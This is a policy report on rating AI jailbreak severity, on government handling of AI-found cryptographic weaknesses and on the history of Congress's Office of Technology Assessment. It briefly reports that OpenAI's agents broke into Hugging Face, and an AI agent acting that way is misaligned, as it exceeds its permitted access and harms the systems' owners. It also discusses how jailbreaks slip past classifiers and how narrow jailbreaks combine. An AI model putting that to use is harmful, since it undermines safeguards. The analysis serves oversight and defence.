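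The baseline affects which requests Fable's safeguards block, as well as how Anthropic rates jailbreaks. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, and it regards searches for easier flaws as low-risk. But a classifier has to act on a request before anyone knows what kind of flaw the code contains, so Anthropic uses a wide "safety margin", deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique reached only into that margin.

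A government laboratory such as CAISI or AISI could choose the baseline instead of leaving the choice to the developer. It could keep a dated list of comparison models and tools, with a fixed budget and a set of unpublished tasks, and test each reported technique against that list. The list would need frequent updates because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a high score for capability gain could soon be out of date.

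### The precedent in software security

Security teams have rated software flaws for two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposed scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS. The basic CVSS score depends on fixed features of a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet and whether they need a password, so Log4Shell still has the score of 10 it received in 2021. The hardest question on Anthropic's scale is what other tools attackers have, which a CVSS rater need not consider.

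Even so, CVSS raters often disagree. Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored several features of common flaws inconsistently. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave a different severity rating than before. Jailbreak raters will probably be less consistent at first, because deciding whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates domain experts" takes more judgement than deciding whether a flaw requires a password. Before officials rely on the scale, its designers should have several people rate the same jailbreaks separately and publish how much the ratings differed.

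A second criticism of CVSS, made in Towards Improving CVSS (Spring et al., 2018, Carnegie Mellon University), is that organisations treat severity as if it were risk. A flaw may be severe in principle but pose little risk to a company that keeps the affected program off the internet. CISA's June directive to repair flaws according to their practical risk is based on the same distinction.

Anthropic's scale comes a little closer to risk, because it takes into account what attackers already have and how easily they could get the technique. But it leaves out the number of targets and the state of their defences. A jailbreak that helps an attacker break into the water companies' meter program would get the same level whether 300 companies ran the flawed version or three. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft, one of Anthropic's partners on the scale, says people should judge an incident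 by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

### Grading one's own product

Anthropic's rule against lowering a level is meant to stop a rater from explaining away a bad result, but it offers limited protection if the rater works for the developer. A developer that wanted a low rating could get one without breaking the rule by choosing a generous baseline, setting the capability gain at zero and ending the assessment there.

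Outside testers already complain about how developers handle such findings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, wrote that developers listen to his organisation but dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave has an interest in outside testing because FAR.AI does it, but he also depends on developers for access and has reason not to annoy them.

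People who report jailbreaks can have the opposite bias. A researcher may want a bounty or publicity, and Amazon competes with Anthropic. So letting the reporter choose the level instead would not be enough. The developer and the reporter could each submit scores with their evidence, and a government laboratory could rerun the comparison if their scores for capability gain differed. Most reports would not need a rerun, because both sides would agree that the jailbreak was trivial.

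Jailbreaks that rate low separately can also be severe in combination. Suppose an attack on a bank takes five steps, Fable's safeguards block its help with all of them, and five people each find a narrow jailbreak for a different step. Each jailbreak might rate CJS-1, but an attacker with all five has the model's help for the whole attack, much as if he had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic allows for this by letting raters raise the level when jailbreaks work together. It is less clear whether they can do so when each jailbreak has already scored zero for capability gain, since the scoring is supposed to stop at that point.

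Only someone who knows about all the open jailbreaks can notice such a combination. At present, that is mainly the developer, because it receives the reports. A laboratory that saw only jailbreaks rated CJS-3 or above would see none of these five.

### What each level should lead to

The July draft does not specify what a government should do at any severity level, although Politico's sources expected the framework to guide government intervention. Anthropic has made promises only about its own conduct. For the most severe class of jailbreaks, it will begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch for reports around the clock. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. None of the four axes measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, although this would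 matter a great deal to officials.

At CJS-0, restricting a model would achieve almost nothing, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Officials should still ask to see the comparison that supports the rating. At CJS-2, they might ask the developer to set a date for blocking the technique, then have CAISI test the fix. Higher levels justify more urgency, but they don't determine the remedy. If a developer can block a CJS-3 jailbreak by the next morning, taking the model away from every hospital and bank that uses it would do more harm than good. If no fix is expected soon and attackers have the technique, a temporary shutdown might be justified even though defenders would also lose access.

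The more alarming of the two scores for Amazon's finding could have justified asking Anthropic to pause Fable for a few days while CAISI compared it with other models on harder code.

Tying each level to a fixed government action would also encourage developers to understate severity. If CJS-3 automatically led to a shutdown, a developer would have a strong reason to rate a jailbreak CJS-2 instead. Officials could reduce that temptation by using the level to trigger an independent check, and deciding on restrictions only after seeing the result.

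### The November version

In early November the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's scale but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The framework has the same four axes under slightly different names, each scored from zero to three, and a baseline that moves as other tools improve. Two axes measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely attackers are to find and use it.

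The Forum gives capability gain more influence by using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should make it harder for a jailbreak with a trivial gain to rate highly just because everyone knows the technique. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and developers should handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. Developers can test this on their own models, but it is a different standard from expert-level help. If the unlocked model is only slightly better than what attackers already have, the jailbreak could still score three on the Forum's scale, while a rater using Anthropic's scale might give it one out of four. Officials will need to ask which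 scale a score came from.

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime. As of early December, no government appears to have adopted either scale or tied a decision to one.

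## How governments handled cryptographic weaknesses found by AI

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the encryption standards that governments want everyone to adopt. Two days later, the NSA announced that AI companies had also found weaknesses in encryption already in use, but it did not name the systems. Anyone could check Anthropic's papers, while only the companies and a few officials knew what weaknesses the NSA was referring to.

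### What the weaknesses threaten

When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser and the bank have to agree on a secret key while strangers may be watching the connection. The bank also has to prove its identity with a digital signature. Both steps depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, depends on factoring. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 and get 3,233, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer. According to Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, breaking RSA with the 617-digit numbers now in use would take many trillions of years.

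A large quantum computer could break RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, as Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains. NIST therefore spent about eight years developing post-quantum standards and published the first three in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. They include ML-KEM, which establishes secret keys, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures.

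ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In a grid with hundreds of dimensions, it is very hard to find the point closest to the centre. Their lattices also have algebraic structure that makes the methods faster but that an attacker might exploit. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that even with this structure, agreeing on a key with ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method.

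The discoveries of late 2026 therefore gave officials a reason to replace current encryption sooner, but also a reason to doubt its replacement, which relied on structured lattices in which a weakness had been found. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, saw "no obvious replacement" if lattice methods proved insecure, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

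### The attack on HAWK

HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for an additional signature standard, had survived two rounds of expert review. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it. The model had worked for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the estimated work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸ for HAWK-256, the smallest version. That is 67 million times less work, and ordinary computers could do it. For HAWK-512 the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, and for HAWK-1024 from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², so attacks on both remained impractical. CyberScoop reported that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore its security, which would remove much of its appeal.

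HAWK's designers withdrew it within a day of the attack's publication. They had already had weeks to study the attack, because Anthropic had shown it to them in June, as qtonicquantum points out. Once it was published, anyone could follow the mathematics or test the attack on fresh HAWK-256 keys, and nobody was yet relying on HAWK for protection. Officials did not have to decide whether to believe Anthropic, because the people with most reason to defend HAWK had withdrawn it.

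Checking such results can take longer than finding them. Anthropic announced a second attack that day, on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reported that Claude developed the attack in about a week, and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

### The four lattice papers

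The most important of Anthropic's November papers describes a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, for certain problems on structured lattices. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows far more slowly with lattice size than that of an exponential attack. Such an algorithm can still take too long to be practical at the sizes people use.

Suppose the best older attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). These formulas are invented, but they have the right general form. At n = 1,000, the older attack takes 2³⁰⁰ steps and the new one about 2⁹⁹⁰, so an attacker would ignore the new one. At n = 10,000, the new attack is faster, taking about 2²³⁴⁶ steps against 2³⁰⁰⁰. Doubling n to 20,000 increases the older attack to 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps but the new one only to about 2²⁹¹⁷. Larger keys would therefore add much less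 security than their designers expected.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are at the small end, where older attacks still work better than Anthropic's method but are also impractical. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reported an estimate that breaking even the smallest versions with Anthropic's method would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Three researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that the necessary computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

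Anthropic still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest methods available, but it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The other three papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices, which make encryption slower. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had already raised some of this doubt in June, when he argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that no expert would now base security on ideal lattices, a closely related structured kind.

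### What a computer-checked proof settles

Anthropic also published proofs of its main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

An episode from 2024 shows why checking proofs in Lean helps. The researcher Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on lattices that, if correct, would have been much more alarming than Anthropic's. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recounts that reviewers then found a mistake in the ninth step, which wrongly assumed that a wave function repeated at regular intervals. Lean's checker would have rejected that step, but until reviewers found the mistake, officials could not have known whether the new standards were safe.

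An official can have her own staff run the checker on a Lean proof, so she does not have to trust Anthropic's mathematicians or wait for others to look for errors. But the checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the definitions it was given. A lattice expert still has to confirm that those definitions describe the problems behind ML-KEM and that the theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper. The official also needs an expert to estimate how much computation the attack would need at real key sizes and whether a better version is likely. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, warned that a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications that people attribute to it.

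An official mainly wants to know whether her agency should keep moving to ML-KEM, and that question remains, in Goldman's terms, esoteric.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of 21 cryptographers, publishes advice online about how to disclose a cryptographic break and communicate with the people affected. Its members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan. They take part as individuals, not on behalf of their universities.

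Anthropic gave its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Other researchers heard about them after an MIT workshop on lattices that month. The group appeared online during the last weekend of November and published its initial assessment days later, on the same day as the papers. By then, some members had had the results for two weeks.

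The group concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards", and it recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. A quantum computer could break RSA or elliptic curves with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack would need, so anyone who delayed would be keeping weaker encryption. But the group expected improvements to the attack soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. It therefore advised users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace a method quickly.

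This agreement may not have been independent. Anthropic chose who saw the drafts, and one of its engineers, Steve Weis, publicised the group's website, although he said the group was independent of the company. Some members also had a professional stake in lattices. Peikert co-wrote a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a structured-lattice problem, a claim that Bernstein disputes. But the group also urged NIST to standardise more methods with different designs, even if that meant some loss of efficiency, which people trying to protect the reputation of lattices would be unlikely to do.

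The papers were public, so nobody had to rely on the group for long. Cloudflare's researchers published their own analysis on 1 December, agreeing that the attack needed hardware far beyond anything that exists, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reported that NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its standards on 3 December after reviewing the research. NIST would be embarrassed if its own standards failed, so its statement alone might not have reassured a sceptic, but it was much more convincing alongside Cloudflare's analysis and a published argument that any cryptographer could challenge.

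### Two weeks of rumours

Rumours about the papers spread before publication, and hardly anyone was free to correct them. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding startling cryptographic results, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The organiser of the MIT workshop changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", which made people more curious. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. Anyone can test guesses against a hash, and someone had recovered the title by the next morning.

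Elon Musk wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that a leading company had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, looked into the claim. Metz reported that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours.

After publication, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to have kept a harmless result secret for so long, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. The result was harmless, but reviewers first had to establish that nobody could extend it to real key sizes, and two weeks seems a reasonable time for that. Anthropic could still have said in the first days of the rumours that a paper on lattices was coming and that it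 did not concern RSA.

### The weaknesses that stayed secret

On 2 December, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use. Newspaper coverage up to the day before had suggested that the scare was over. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA added that the advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat.

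Press reports often quoted the NSA as calling the discoveries a "significant threat", but the full sentence, in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, applied those words to the discoveries together with existing concerns about quantum computing. The statement's phrase "immediate and widespread" doesn't rule out an expensive attack on a few targets. An attack that cost $10 million per key would not threaten the public, but a foreign intelligence service might pay that to read one embassy's messages. No official has said that the weaknesses allow such an attack.

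Nine companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice to move to post-quantum methods faster. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." But briefed companies had asked the government for more detail, according to Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), which summarised reporting by the Financial Times. If they knew too little to find a mistake in the claim, their endorsement added little evidence that it was correct. Several had also been promoting the same move for years.

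On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they were the source. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, they said that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported the flaws to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld their methods and exact discovery dates, and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping with such attacks. They also moved up the conversion of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

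Anthropic had very probably reported the weaknesses it had found before it published the lattice papers. The NSA had approached the two companies about such research before the rumours began, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. This was true of the four papers, but many readers took it to mean that AI had found nothing wrong with the encryption they were using. Anthropic may not have been allowed to mention its other findings, but officials should note that a precise and truthful statement about one discovery can mislead people about a company's discoveries as a whole.

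### What Britain and Germany could confirm

Britain gave the clearest outside support. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" and confirmed that it concerned algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He did not give the specifics, so outsiders cannot tell whether GCHQ's mathematicians checked the work themselves or only read the NSA's conclusions. His statement would be strong evidence if they checked it themselves.

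Germany's BSI told AFP on 2 December only that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI could undermine current encryption, a statement that required no briefing. The contrast resembles the one in the spring, when Britain had access to Mythos but the European Commission did not.

Whitehouse also reassured the public that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. That is encouraging for the secrecy of messages, but the figure may not cover signatures, which identify banks and prove that software updates are genuine. In 2025, Patton and Schwabe described Cloudflare as only beginning its major push to convert signatures to post-quantum versions. If the undisclosed weaknesses affect signatures, a browser that uses ML-KEM could still make an encrypted connection to an impostor.

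The National Cyber Security Centre kept its target of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Kemi Badenoch, leader of the opposition, called 2031 "too long", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. She had no more information than other outsiders, but she could have cited OpenAI and Anthropic, which knew what they had found and chose to finish by mid-2027. Their systems are newer than a railway's, so they may be able to move faster, and they also hold model weights that foreign spies would like to steal. Still, an official who cannot see the evidence should ask those who can why their deadlines are four years apart.

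The American government had not settled its own dates either. A June memo from the White House budget office gave agencies until the end of 2030 to convert key establishment in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to convert digital signatures. On 3 December, NIST promised a faster timetable but did not publish one.

### Whether to pause the research

Reports differ on what the NSA asked the companies to do. The Financial Times reported that the NSA wanted them to pause research on breaking encryption or confine it to small teams that would coordinate closely with the agency. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked them to suspend the research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about it.

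The companies answered indirectly in their joint statement, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this to mean that the companies were continuing the research. But they had restricted access to the findings, so they may have accepted small teams while rejecting a complete halt.

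Some people inside the companies shared the NSA's concern. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet", The Standard reported, citing The Information. If a company finds a way to break encryption, others will want to steal it. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI could not assume that a model would use such a method only where it was allowed to.

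The best evidence for Goldwasser's view is that two rival companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. Others can probably do the same once their models are good enough. By July, open-weight models were only months behind the leading models in cyber capability, although the gap in mathematical research may be different.

But the value of finding a weakness early also depends on what defenders do with the warning. Suppose a hostile state would find a weakness on its own in 12 months, and banks need 18 months to replace the affected method. If an American company finds it today and the banks start at once, they are exposed for six months. If the company pauses its research and the banks start only when the attacks begin, they are exposed for 18 months. Even if the company's method leaks after three months, the banks are exposed for 15 months, three fewer than if the company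 had paused.

If the banks had instead already begun replacing the method because of quantum computers, and would finish in 18 months regardless, the research could only do harm. They would be exposed for six months without the research or if the discovery stayed secret, but for 15 months if it leaked. Goldwasser's argument is therefore strongest if a discovery makes people move faster. OpenAI and Anthropic did move faster, and NIST plans to, but Britain kept its dates.

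Goldwasser's case is easier to accept for methods that few people use yet. The attack on HAWK did the public no harm, but finding it once billions of devices used HAWK would have been a disaster. Vaikuntanathan told NPR that companies with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography because nothing else would do more to build trust in it. A sensible restriction would apply only to attacks on methods already in wide use. For those attacks, having small teams work on secure computers and report their findings promptly to the government would address much of the NSA's concern without leaving the discoveries to adversaries.

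### What secrecy buys

The three disclosures gave officials, allies and outsiders very different opportunities to check the claims.

| Discovery | American officials | Allied governments | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack (July) | The full method, with small keys to test it on | The same | The same |
| Lattice papers (November) | Drafts before publication, then the papers and Lean proofs | The papers and Lean proofs | The papers and Lean proofs |
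| Weaknesses in current encryption (December) | The companies' reports | Enough for Britain to call the discovery valid; unknown for most others | Public statements and the companies' behaviour |

Withholding a method forces attackers to find it themselves, which may take months or years. But the announcement revealed that there was something to find and that AI models could find it. Defenders can also give hints about a secret by responding to it. On 3 December, according to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Quantum computers may be the only reason, but anyone looking for the undisclosed weaknesses will have noticed the move.

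Secrecy also harms defenders. A hospital with two outdated systems cannot tell which one to fix first if it doesn't know which algorithm is weak. Independent cryptographers cannot look for related flaws or check that the recommended replacement solves the whole problem. Governments could reduce this harm by naming the affected algorithms while withholding the methods. The names would also help attackers narrow their search, so it makes sense to wait to publish them until the most exposed organisations have had a chance to act.

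Officials can test many claims about encryption without learning the method. To test a claim about factoring, a government laboratory could choose two large secret primes, give the company their product and ask it to find the primes. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. If the weakness makes an attack faster but still impractical, the laboratory could use smaller keys, as outsiders could with HAWK-256. The same test would let an ally such as Germany confirm a weakness without learning how to exploit it. This kind of test would not work for the lattice papers, because nobody has the quantum computer that the attack requires.

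### Why governments were better prepared

Governments handled these discoveries more calmly than they had handled Fable 5 in June. They already had a remedy and mainly had to decide how quickly to apply it. In June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14412, on protecting the country from advanced cryptographic attacks. NSA (2026) announced measures under it on 1 October, two months before the warning. Quantum computers were already a good reason to follow the advice of 2 December, so it was sound even for someone who doubted the secret findings.

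Governments also had decades of experience with public cryptography, including an independent American study of cryptography policy in 1996. NIST's process for choosing standards invites outsiders to attack the candidates. In 2022 two researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST's Lily Chen called the attack a positive sign that researchers were taking the challenge seriously, according to FedScoop's *NIST post-quantum algorithm candidate's future uncertain, with second attack proposed*. MATZOV, the Israeli army's encryption centre, consulted NIST for several months and then published improved attacks on the methods that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. MATZOV estimated that these attacks brought the methods' security below the required threshold. NIST still adopted the methods, after years of open argument about such estimates.

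A cryptographer can state how many operations an attack requires, and other cryptographers can recompute the number. AI testing has no comparable measure yet. When Anthropic and the White House argued about Amazon's jailbreak, they had no common measure and no published comparison to use.

Much of this expertise sits outside government, and NIST depends on it. The review group was formed only the weekend before its first assessment, and it could do nothing publicly about the secret weaknesses. It mainly asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which methods had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent. Peikert had argued ten days earlier that failed attacks are useful evidence too, and that companies should give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models. If OpenAI disclosed that it had spent a million dollars using a model to attack ML-KEM and found nothing,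 officials would have a better reason to trust ML-KEM than any they have now.

Government expertise is also less secure than its history suggests. In August 2025, the NSA lost its chief data scientist, Vinh Nguyen, a leading expert on AI and cryptology, when the administration revoked his security clearance. The agency's acting director had pleaded to keep him, according to The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Ignored Plea From NSA Official to Not Fire Top Mind*. A NIST official told CyberScoop that his staff had made progress "in spite of the loss" of colleagues.

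The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a secret weakness in widely used encryption helps it spy on foreigners. If AI companies do this research only in small teams that coordinate with the NSA, the agency will learn about new weaknesses before almost anyone who needs protection from them. The NSA warned the public in December, but Congress has no independent way to tell how long it waited or what it left out. On 30 November, two Democratic members of the House asked for a classified briefing with both companies, CISA, NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

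## Earlier bodies that gave independent technical advice

To learn how serious a secret weakness in encryption is, members of Congress have to ask the companies that found it or the agencies those companies told. Congress faced a similar problem in 1963, when Senator Edward Bartlett said that committees judging a scientific programme too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. To get independent advice, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment as a permanent office of its own in 1972. Two decades later, it ordered a one-off study of cryptography by outside experts, most of whom received security clearances.

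### A technical office for Congress

A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The director sat on the board without a vote, and the board's chair alternated between the House and the Senate. Any committee chair could ask for a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board and the director could also start one.

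*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, described how the office worked. It had about 145 permanent staff, around 100 of them scientists, engineers, physicians and lawyers. A full assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost $500,000 on average. An outside panel of 12 to 20 people, including representatives of industry, labour and consumers, usually met three times to criticise the work, and up to 100 outsiders might review it. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, but the director and the board had to approve the report.

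The reports set out options without recommending one. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University argued that members often want a trustworthy account of their choices, with the pros and cons of each, rather than to be told what to do. Leaving out recommendations also let members who disagreed about policy use the same report. But choosing which options to include already involves judgement, as Richard Sclove objected in a report for the Wilson Center. For example, a study of Mythos that compared delaying the model with restricting it, but left out giving it to hospitals early, would favour caution even if it recommended nothing.

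The office could require federal agencies to give it information, but the law barred it from running laboratories. If Congress revived it under the same law, it could not build a cyber range like AISI's. It would have to pay others to run tests or rely on results from bodies such as CAISI.

### The study of missile defence

In March 1983, President Reagan called for research that would lead to a defence against nuclear missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment expected Congress to ask about the idea, so it hired Ashton Carter, a former employee then at MIT, to study it. Carter had full access to classified information and spent three days at the Livermore weapons laboratory.

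The plan was to use lasers and other beam weapons against Soviet missiles during the boost phase, while their engines were burning and before they released their warheads. Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, pointed out that the Soviet Union could shorten this phase. The American MX missile burned for three minutes, but studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile of about the same size, with 25% less payload, could finish in under a minute. Its engines would also burn out inside the atmosphere, which some beams cannot penetrate.

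If a laser satellite needed five seconds to destroy each missile, it could destroy 36 in three minutes but only 12 in one. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 missiles, so stopping them all at once would take 39 satellites above the launch sites with three minutes available, or 117 with one. The whole fleet would have to be much larger, because most satellites would be over other parts of the world. The five seconds is an invented figure, but for any figure, the Soviet Union could triple the number of satellites America needed by changing its rockets to cut the time available from three minutes to one. Carter could therefore judge the plan before anyone had designed the weapons.

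Warner quotes the paper's conclusion that success was very unlikely and should not be "the basis of public expectation or national policy". The first part is a technical forecast, but the second is close to a recommendation. A supporter of the programme could accept the forecast and still want the research, perhaps because a partial defence would protect some American missiles. Carter discussed less ambitious defences separately, but the conclusion made it easier for opponents to call the paper political.

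The Pentagon formally asked the office to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". The director, John Gibbons, had three analysts review it. The analysts commended the paper and advised him not to withdraw it, but Warner considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Members of Congress who could not follow the physics had little reason to prefer either side's experts. The review would have helped them more if the Pentagon and the office had chosen the reviewers together.

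The office had also bypassed its usual checks. Carter's work was a background paper, which did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend on his own authority. Board members received it on a Monday, a senator released it on Tuesday, and Gibbons read large parts of it to a Senate committee on Wednesday. Newspapers and politicians then treated it as the office's official judgement. Congress got the analysis about a year after Reagan's speech, but it lacked the panel and the board approval that might have protected it from charges of bias.

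Warner's most serious complaint was about secrecy. An Army official had warned Carter and his manager that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the Pentagon's missile defence office. Warner reports that they sought clearance from neither. Carter wrote that an unclassified paper could give a fully adequate picture, because the physics was well known and the plans were too vague for secret details to matter. He was probably right, but his text could still have contained secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment and the Pentagon afterwards began drafting a standard clearance procedure.

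The full assessment took a year and a half. Carter sat on its panel with a Bell Labs executive and a director at a nuclear weapons laboratory. The assessment found that no defence could protect the whole population but that one might protect "a substantial fraction" of American weapons from a first strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*. This finding was more useful than Carter's verdict to a member of Congress deciding what to fund, because it separated the goal the technology might meet from the one it could not.

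None of this ended the programme. In 1988, after two more years of work, the office reported a good chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time anyone needed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure*. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a report by the office that called the system unworkable. He was then reviewing a Pentagon panel's advice to cut the first deployment sharply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). He may have been more willing to accept unwelcome advice from his own advisers than from Congress's.

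### Why Congress closed the office

Slowness was probably the most common complaint. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after the decisions they concerned. Several participants at a 2018 Georgetown workshop said that reports could take 18 months or more. Defenders replied that the office also gave briefings, testimony and short memos while its studies were under way. Representative Rush Holt added in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful, which shows that they were good but does not answer Walker's complaint about timing.

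Critics on the right and the left accused the office of bias. One Republican left the board in 1977, saying that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office, while critics on the left called it a rubber stamp for the White House. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that the office had been obsessed with discrediting Reagan's missile defence. Holt replied that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". Even Warner, a critic, thought the office's quality controls were about as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies, which is better evidence than praise from the office's supporters.

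In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress was looking for savings. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort, said the Office of Technology Assessment had "good, solid professionals" but duplicated what other agencies could do. Senator Daniel Inouye disagreed, arguing that one of those agencies consisted of auditors and accountants and another was busy answering members' requests. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a history written during the dispute, found that the objections to the office closely resembled those raised before it existed. Congress ended the office's funding, which had reached $21.3 million a year, or about $33 million in 2019 prices.

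The evenly divided board had made it hard for one party to control the office, but it could not stop a majority from abolishing it. The House did not appoint its members to the board that year.

### The cryptography committee

In the early 1990s, the US government worried that strong encryption would stop police and intelligence agencies from reading messages. It restricted exports of encryption products and promoted key escrow, in which a third party keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain with legal authority. Companies and privacy groups objected, and officials often replied that critics would agree if they could see the secret evidence. In November 1993, Congress required the Pentagon to commission an independent study from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The law also required the Pentagon to make the NSA cooperate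 fully.

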